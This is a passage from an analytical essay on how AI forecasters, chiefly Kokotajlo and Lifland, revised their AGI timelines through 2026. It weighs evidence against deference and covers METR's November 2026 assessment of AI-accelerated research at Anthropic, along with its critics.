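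Private evidence is a more plausible explanation, since OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. But the record does not show when Kokotajlo first used GPT-4, and he later wrote that his timelines were already short when he joined OpenAI and that things had mostly gone as he expected.

His new colleagues could also have influenced him. But in OpenAI's informal vote of early 2020, half the staff expected AGI within 15 years, which implies a median of about 2035. Unless their timelines had shortened a lot since then, deferring to the typical colleague would have made his forecast later, though he may have listened to those with the shortest timelines.

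It is unclear when he joined OpenAI. The AI Futures Project's list gives both early 2022 and late 2022, and Astral Codex Ten's account suggests the middle of the year. If he joined early, he had inside access for months before his median moved. If he joined late, he got that access at about the same time as he changed his mind, and the influence of OpenAI's models can't be separated from that of its staff. The shift was also small. He usually gave only a year, so a move from "2029" to "2027" could be anything from just over one year to almost three.

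His median then stayed at 2027 for two years, through the release of GPT-4 and the announcements of o1 and o3. Lifland explained why in episode 50 of the AXRP podcast. Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks that require noticing and correcting mistakes, and that companies had hardly begun to train for those. In 2024 he also couldn't find a benchmark that seemed likely to challenge AI beyond 2027. Someone who already expected the new models, from older results or inside knowledge, would have had little reason to change their forecast when they came out.

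### Lifland, 2021 to November 2025

| Date of forecast | Median | Stated reason | Nearest major release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Similar to Holden Karnofsky's forecast | GPT-3 |
| July 2022 | 2050 | He had underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU | Minerva |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Forgotten; probably faster progress, such as GPT-4, and perhaps Cotra's revision | GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly forgotten; time spent with people who had shorter timelines | None |
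| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from a forecasting model; high scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills | o1, o3 (announced) |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Results from the finished model | o3 |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model; evidence that AI could slow programmers down | GPT-5 (not yet out) |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model | Claude Opus 4.5 |

Lifland's 2021 forecast for transformative AI already depended on other people's views. It was close to Karnofsky's, and he generally discounted short timelines because he thought people interested in AI safety were biased towards them or selected for holding them.

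His July 2022 revision is the clearest response to evidence in either record. He named two benchmarks on which he and the crowd had "badly underestimated progress", and Steinhardt's contest had recorded the crowd's forecasts before the results were known. He made the revision before news of Cotra's shorter timeline reached the Effective Altruism Forum on 3 August, so he wasn't copying her announcement. His median moved ten years earlier, and his probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from a little over 10% to about 20%.

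His next shift was larger, at 12 years, and he has forgotten exactly why he made it. The 2038 figure may also be for a different milestone, since it came from a survey at a workshop on AI scenarios, while his earlier figures were for transformative AI.

Lifland has also partly forgotten why he moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, but thinks it was at least partly due to "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". He doesn't name these people, but he would have heard their arguments as well as their forecasts. He had started work on *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo early that year, when Kokotajlo's median was 2027, 11 years earlier than his own. Moving three years toward that median was moderate deference to a colleague who had spent longer on the question and had worked at OpenAI. It would be herding only if Lifland gave Kokotajlo's view more weight than Kokotajlo's knowledge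 justified, and he can no longer tell whether he did.

The gap between the two medians shrank from 31 years in 2021 to 11 in January 2024 and three in April 2025, almost entirely because Lifland's median changed. Judging by the dates alone, Lifland could have been following a prominent colleague, or could have been a sceptic who discovered that the colleague had been right. Lifland's reasons give some support to both explanations.

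### Why both forecasts lengthened in 2025

Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, two months after OpenAI announced o3. Lifland and Jurkovic persuaded him by arguing that one should forecast when AI would reach the top of a benchmark and then add time for the gaps between the benchmark and real work. But he suspected that he found this convincing because events such as the slowdown in pretraining (the first stage of training, on large amounts of text) had already shaped his intuitions.

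In August he moved his forecast to the end of 2029 after talking to Greenblatt, who had just lengthened his own timeline. GPT-5 was released that month, but Greenblatt told a reader of his post for Redwood Research that most of his update had come from elsewhere, and that he had used the release as an occasion to write up his changes for the year.

The forecasting model had a larger effect. The version published with *AI 2027* gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, using Lifland's middle estimate for every input and assuming that AI's time horizon would grow faster than exponentially. Its replacement, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), gave December 2031. The group breaks down the five-year difference roughly as follows:

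- **Less help from AI, two years.** The old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would keep improving twice as fast. It ignored the fact that discoveries get harder to make. It also overestimated how much the systems before a superhuman coder would speed up research, partly because of a bug.
- **Slower growth in resources, one year.** The new model expects the leading company's computing power and workforce to grow more slowly.
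- **Experiments, one year.** The old model counted researchers' labour but left out the computing power they need for experiments.
- **New estimates for other inputs, one year.** About 0.6 of this came from AI's time horizon growing more slowly than expected, measured at an 80% success rate.

Only that last 0.6 of a year clearly came from new capability evidence. The group says its improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence did. In the AXRP interview, Lifland credited an outside reader, Peter Johnson, with helping him find problems in the old model, and said the commenter titotal had also made some good points. These criticisms lengthened his timeline but contained no new evidence about what AI could do.

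Lifland's own forecasts changed less than the model's because he had never fully trusted it. His median for a superhuman coder had been 2030 when the old model's was December 2028. Kokotajlo's intuition was that AI was less than five years from fully automating coding, but he mostly adopted the new model's result instead.

Kokotajlo also mentioned having private information that pointed towards shorter timelines. On 30 December 2025 he adopted the new model's median as his own, but wrote that he would revisit it in one to three months and expected to move it somewhat earlier. He had done so by April. This resembles the predictable updating that Yudkowsky complained about, unless Kokotajlo also saw a smaller chance of a large move later. He may have meant this, since he had made his distribution wider than the model's in both directions. If he expected his timelines to shorten on average,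 he should have shortened them in December.

Newspapers overstated the lengthening. In a note added to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI when they published the scenario, and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year comes before the median when a distribution has a long tail of late dates. Several newspapers compared the old most likely year with a new median, and some also mistook Lifland's settings on the group's website for Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026.

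### How fast events moved compared with *AI 2027*

In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) scored each numerical prediction for pace, where 1 meant on schedule and 0.5 meant half as fast. Its overall estimate was about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%.

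The best score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software problems, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI's coding time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace the old model implied, but only 0.66 times the pace on the group's published graph, because the graph contained an error.

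The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflects measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which don't directly show what AI can do in practice. The score for how much AI speeds up AI research was only 17%. Much of that shortfall existed before the scenario began, because the group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. Still, this speed-up is the measure that matters most to their forecast, and one of the hardest to observe.

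By July, with more data, the estimate had risen to about 75%. In August the group also dropped some old predictions from the comparison and put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on the method. Part of the increase may come from dropping those predictions.

Even the lower figure doesn't justify all of the lengthening in 2025. In *AI 2027*, AI automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. At 65% of that pace, and allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, those events would start in about mid-2028. When Lifland and Kokotajlo published that calculation, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Their later dates were due more to their new model than to the slow pace of progress.

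### The April and August 2026 updates

In 2026 both forecasters focused on the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is a lower bar than the superhuman coder.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
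| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, their medians for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier, to roughly mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes this mainly to faster progress in coding. METR had revised its time-horizon measurements and added new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. In January both forecasters had thought the horizon was doubling every 5.5 months, but now Kokotajlo thought it was doubling every four months and Lifland every 4.5.

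Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. If horizons double every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months, so a substantial part of the shift depends on his impression of one model. The group also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept saying that automated AI research was close. It reasoned that if nobody at the companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be good evidence against one, so the fact that some did had to count slightly in favour.

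By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had added two more ways to forecast the automated coder, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. The second method contains the most explicit deference in either record, and the effect of that deference can be calculated.

Anthropic's staff estimated in surveys that AI made them 1.25 times as fast in September 2025 and four times as fast in April 2026. By these estimates, the speedup above 1 grew twelvefold in seven months, from 0.25 to 3. It doubled about every two months, or every 3.5 months after adjusting for Mythos Preview being ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months because he partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had a subjective sense that growth was slower.

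Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2 and the speed-up from an automated coder at 20. The extra speed (the speed-up minus 1) must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings. The automated coder arrives in May 2028 if each doubling takes five months, or in November 2027 if each takes 3.5 months. Deferring to his colleagues made this simple forecast about six months later. Deferring was probably sensible, since Anthropic's employees may overestimate how much AI helps them and the two surveys differed. The earlier one covered heavy users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

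His overall median was earlier than May 2028 because it used a fuller model and all three methods. He was struck that the methods gave nearly the same date "independently", and this made him slightly more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs to all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple model's results before choosing his own inputs for it. The August forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Some earlier forecasts left this unclear, so part of the small shift since April may come from a change in the question.

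OpenAI's Astra had no effect on the August forecasts. One author told a reader that the forecasting model already accounted for more powerful systems every few months. Three months later, a METR report changed the forecasts substantially.

Working together has not brought the two forecasters into agreement. A commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* noted that their AGI medians were no closer than before and, relative to the time remaining, were moving further apart. Lifland found this "somewhat concerning", and another reply, apparently from Kokotajlo, suggested that they should discuss it more. If deference were the main influence on their forecasts, two people who share an office and a model should have converged by now. More discussion might bring their forecasts closer, but it would then be harder to tell whether either had learned something or had deferred to the other.

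### Other forecasters, 2023 to 2026

The chart of named forecasters posted on LessWrong in April 2026 provides a check on whether these two are typical. It covers forecasters who had published at least two dated forecasts, with some indication of uncertainty, for a milestone close to AI doing most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

- **2023 and 2024.** Most people moved earlier. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, was one of the exceptions.
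- **2025.** Most moved later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Benjamin Todd was the only one to move earlier.
- **January to April 2026.** Everyone who revised moved earlier, including the person who made the chart.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The chart groups forecasts into four dates, so it can't show who moved first, which a test for herding would need. Its maker applied definitions loosely and often had to guess the 80% ranges. People who kept the same forecast don't count as having revised, and several who did revise know each other's work well. The maker also revised their own forecast partly because others had revised theirs, which would by itself produce some of this agreement.

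*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, by 80,000 Hours podcast host Wiblin (2026), describes the same swings in general opinion. Opinion about AI was gloomy in October 2025 and reversed within two months, after programmers tried Claude Opus 4.5. Yet Epoch AI's capabilities index kept rising at its faster rate throughout the gloomy period. Wiblin concludes that moods about AI have swung somewhat independently of the technology since 2021. The reversal still had a real cause, because programmers could now hand over whole projects that earlier systems had failed at. An index that averages about 40 benchmarks could easily fail to show such a change.

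### Sorting the reasons

The table sorts each shift in Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts by its main stated reason, though several had more than one. The August 2026 entries are for the automated coder, and the rest are for AGI or its nearest equivalent.

| Main reason | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | August 2025: 1.5 years later; April 2026: 1.5 earlier | July 2022: 10 earlier; April 2026: 1.5 earlier |
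| Modelling | February 2025: 1 later; November 2025 to January 2026: 1 later; August 2026: about 0.5 earlier | December 2024: 3 earlier; April 2025: 1 earlier; July 2025: 2 later; November 2025: 2 later; August 2026: about 0.5 earlier |
| Social influence | None | Mid-2024: 3 earlier |
| Unknown | Early 2020: 20 earlier; November 2020: 20 earlier; August 2021: 1 earlier; December 2022: 2 earlier | January 2024: 12 earlier |

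Kokotajlo's median fell by 43 years between 2018 and 2022, with no recorded reason for any of the change. Lifland's fell by 29 years between 2021 and April 2025. He attributes 10 of those years mainly to evidence, four to modelling and three to social influence, and the other 12 are unexplained. The forecasters documented their reasons best from late 2024 onwards, when their timelines were already short and most changes were a year or two in either direction.

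Evidence may have contributed to the changes labelled "unknown". GPT-3 probably explains much of the fall in Kokotajlo's forecast in 2020, and GPT-4 much of the fall in Lifland's by 2024. Converting single probabilities into medians and the change of milestone also account for some of the 43 years.

The single entry for social influence is probably an undercount, because people rarely notice that they have moved towards their friends' views, and seldom say so when they do. Kokotajlo's August 2025 shift could go in the same row, since he reached it in a conversation with Greenblatt, but Greenblatt's reasons were mostly about evidence. Social influence can also affect the shifts attributed to modelling, because someone has to choose a model's inputs. In August 2026, Kokotajlo chose one input partly by deferring to two colleagues.

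Kokotajlo and Lifland are also unusual in that they forecast AI for a living, publish their mistakes and have critics who check their work, so they probably respond to evidence more carefully than most of their readers. A reader who moved their AGI forecast from 2040 to 2030 after *AI 2027* came out may have done so only because Kokotajlo and Lifland seemed knowledgeable.

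## Revisions after the METR report of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Within two weeks, several well-known forecasters had announced much shorter timelines. No other case in the record has so many revisions so soon after one dated piece of evidence. But most of the people who revised their timelines had not seen the most important evidence, because Anthropic had removed it from the published version of the report.

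### How METR made its estimate

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

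The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index (AECI) and includes unreleased models. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

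METR's overall judgment of "around twice" the old rate also drew on the interviews and the redacted data. It applies only to well-specified tasks, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. METR said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising either.

METR then guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

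### The AI Futures Project's new forecasts

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published new forecasts for two milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. A superhuman AI researcher is roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. A top-expert-dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

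In August Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In November all the authors thought one would probably arrive during 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. The group defines AGI in much the same way as top-expert-dominating AI, and in April Kokotajlo's median for AGI was mid-2029 and Lifland's was mid-2033. The November forecasts, like the August ones, assume no major deliberate slowdown.

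The authors named METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change, and also extrapolated several trends:

- **Research taste**, meaning AI's judgment about which ideas to pursue, gave July or September 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher.
- **Staff estimates** of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028.
- **Anthropic's automation data**, which show how much of its research AI does and with how much human help, gave late 2027.
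- **AI's effect on software research** per point on Epoch AI's index gave July or December 2027.

They also filtered the simulated futures from their full forecasting model, keeping only those that matched METR's estimate. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The median was later when they also required AI's contribution in May 2026 to have been small. The methods gave broadly similar results, but as in August, the same group chose all of them, and several use data from Anthropic.

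AI-driven acceleration was now calculated to be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February, however, Lifland and Kokotajlo had found that AI's effect on the speed of AI research was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. Either the effect grew very suddenly, or at least one of the two estimates is badly wrong.

### How far a 4% surprise can move a forecast

Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. If the pace of progress doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the doubling on a ratio scale, the factor would be close to that, at about 1.74 (2^0.8). In August, the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

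Bayes' rule shows what such a surprise can do. Suppose a forecaster gave a 25% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 and a 4% chance of the speed-up. If she then learns that the speed-up has happened, her new probability should be

0.25 × P(speed-up, if the researcher arrives by then) ÷ 0.04

How far she should move depends on how much more likely she thought the speed-up was if the AI researcher would arrive by then than if it wouldn't. If she thought it equally likely either way, she should stay at 25%. If she gave it a 9.6% chance in the first case and 2.1% in the second, she should move to 60%. The 4% only sets a limit, because an event with that probability can't make anything more than 25 times as likely.

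A large difference is reasonable to expect, since AI that speeds up research this much is a step towards AI that does all of it. But the forecaster has only read METR's estimate of the speed-up, not observed it herself. Suppose METR had an 80% chance of publishing such an estimate if the speed-up were real and a 10% chance if it weren't. Because she had thought the speed-up so unlikely, she should now give it only a 25% chance of being real, and her forecast should rise from 25% to about 33%. Her forecast would pass 50% only if the 10% chance were instead around 1%.

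She could also decide that her old model was wrong. If she had given equal weight to that model and to another that gave the speed-up a 20% chance, observing the speed-up would reduce the old model's weight from 50% to 17%. Lifland and colleagues think their model was wrong somewhere, but their analysis was preliminary and they couldn't settle on a cause. Their large shift is defensible if they trust METR a great deal or had only moderate confidence in their own model.

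### Who else moved

Cotra was among the first to respond. She now works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She reasoned that doubling overall progress would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, because they are only one of its inputs. Researchers' labour is also only one input to better algorithms, so she squared that figure to get a labour speed-up of four to nine times. She then raised it to about ten because discoveries get harder to make.

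Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also announced short timelines. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) presents their announcements as reactions to METR's findings. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), an article about AI speeding up research, covers the shift by the forecasting group Sentinel.

| Who | Date in November | Forecast or change | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
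| Cotra | 6th | A simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year | METR's report and her own calculations |
| Benjamin Todd | By the 9th | Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and is plausibly near full automation by the end of that year | His own extrapolation from Anthropic's data |
| AI Futures Project | 10th | A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Mainly METR's report, plus its own models |
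| Paul Christiano | By the 18th | Possible AI takeover within six to 12 months | METR's report, according to Mowshowitz |
| Dwarkesh Patel | By the 18th | Superintelligence by 2030 | METR's report, according to Mowshowitz; he had also interviewed Christiano |
| Sentinel | By the 19th | Superhuman AI in about 2028 instead of 2031 | AI speeding up research |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | 9th and 18th | Only a minor change; a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely | He had already moved |
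| Karthik Tadepalli | 22nd | Does not expect superintelligence in 2027 | Second thoughts about METR's findings, which he had first endorsed |

Only Sentinel's row gives the same forecaster's date before and after, so the table can't show how far most of these people moved. None of them cites another person's forecast as the main reason for their revision, but they were in close contact. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Cotra's draft four days before publishing their own update. Greenblatt helped Cotra with her modelling, and Tadepalli used one of Greenblatt's models.

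In April, Greenblatt had also written, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, that he would radically shorten his timelines if AI were as useful to Anthropic as having its technical staff do everything four times as fast. He thought this very unlikely. In October, Anthropic employees said in informal emoji polls on the company's chat system that its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. If that were accurate, it would easily meet Greenblatt's condition, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

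### Should they have moved earlier?

Mowshowitz thinks people who made major updates in November were mostly correcting an earlier mistake. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, he wrote, "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago." He was surprised that so many people, including METR, found the results surprising. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, but about six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 times in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5.

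Other public statements support him. In May, Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in Import AI (2026) that there was at least a 60% chance that AI research would need no human involvement by the end of 2028, an estimate he said he had based on publicly available information. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In the week of METR's report, Anthropic said in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

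Anthropic has an interest in seeming to be ahead, so it was reasonable for outsiders to discount its claims until an independent group had looked at the data. Kokotajlo had discounted the staff's own estimates for this reason in August. Some of the evidence was also private. Brinsa reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July.

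Mowshowitz's charge is therefore stronger against people who ignored the public figures from September than against those who discounted them. He also worries that some people now go too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a serious possibility.

### The case against such a large shift

In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist offered another explanation for the faster trend. OpenAI's rate of improvement on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from training models to reason, a year later. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's acceleration, because coding agents weren't good enough then. This explanation fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers,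 and its view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph several ways. A single jump when Anthropic developed Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fitted the data well. dprkay still thought the current rate was probably about double, but that it had been nearer 1.5 for much of 2026, and allowed that the whole pattern could be noise.

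Tadepalli had written an explainer that largely supported METR before he changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power used for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the growth of computing power for experiments would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. Tadepalli expects that Anthropic did increase this growth, since more productive researchers can make use of more experiments.

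He also doubts the large estimates of how much AI helps researchers. He calculates that if AI made each of its researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of them to giving up its best models. In an OpenAI survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's computing power, to keep OpenAI's best models instead of going back to GPT-5.2, an older one. That implies a speed-up of about 1.3, which leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already provided.

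Tadepalli points out that even if METR is right about AI research, it did not study whether automated research would lead quickly to superintelligence. People with long timelines often think that AI will lack data for skills outside AI research. METR's findings give them little reason to change that view, though these people may need to expect the superhuman AI researcher sooner. Tadepalli also calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric" and mentions posts by readers who said the results made them feel physically ill.

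### What readers have to take on trust

METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are redacted, so readers can't examine them. Readers can still examine the AECI scores, as dprkay did.

Much of the surprise relative to the forecasts depends on AI's share of the doubling, a figure that METR itself calls a guess and that outsiders can't check. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.74, which was very unlikely under the August models. If its share is 40%, the factor is 1.32, close to the top of the range Greenblatt had expected.

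It is still sensible to defer to METR because its staff saw the data, kept control of their conclusions, and disclosed that one of them had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but added that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. His agreement isn't independent evidence, since he was looking at the same company's data and has an interest in how people see the company.

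A forecaster who shortened their timelines in November may therefore have been responding to real evidence that only METR and Anthropic had seen. Anyone who then shortens them again because Cotra, the AI Futures Project and Patel did is probably counting much of METR's judgment several times. If METR overestimated AI's share, many of these forecasts will be too early for the same reason. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports this. A subpoena could let someone outside the two organisations check the 80% figure.
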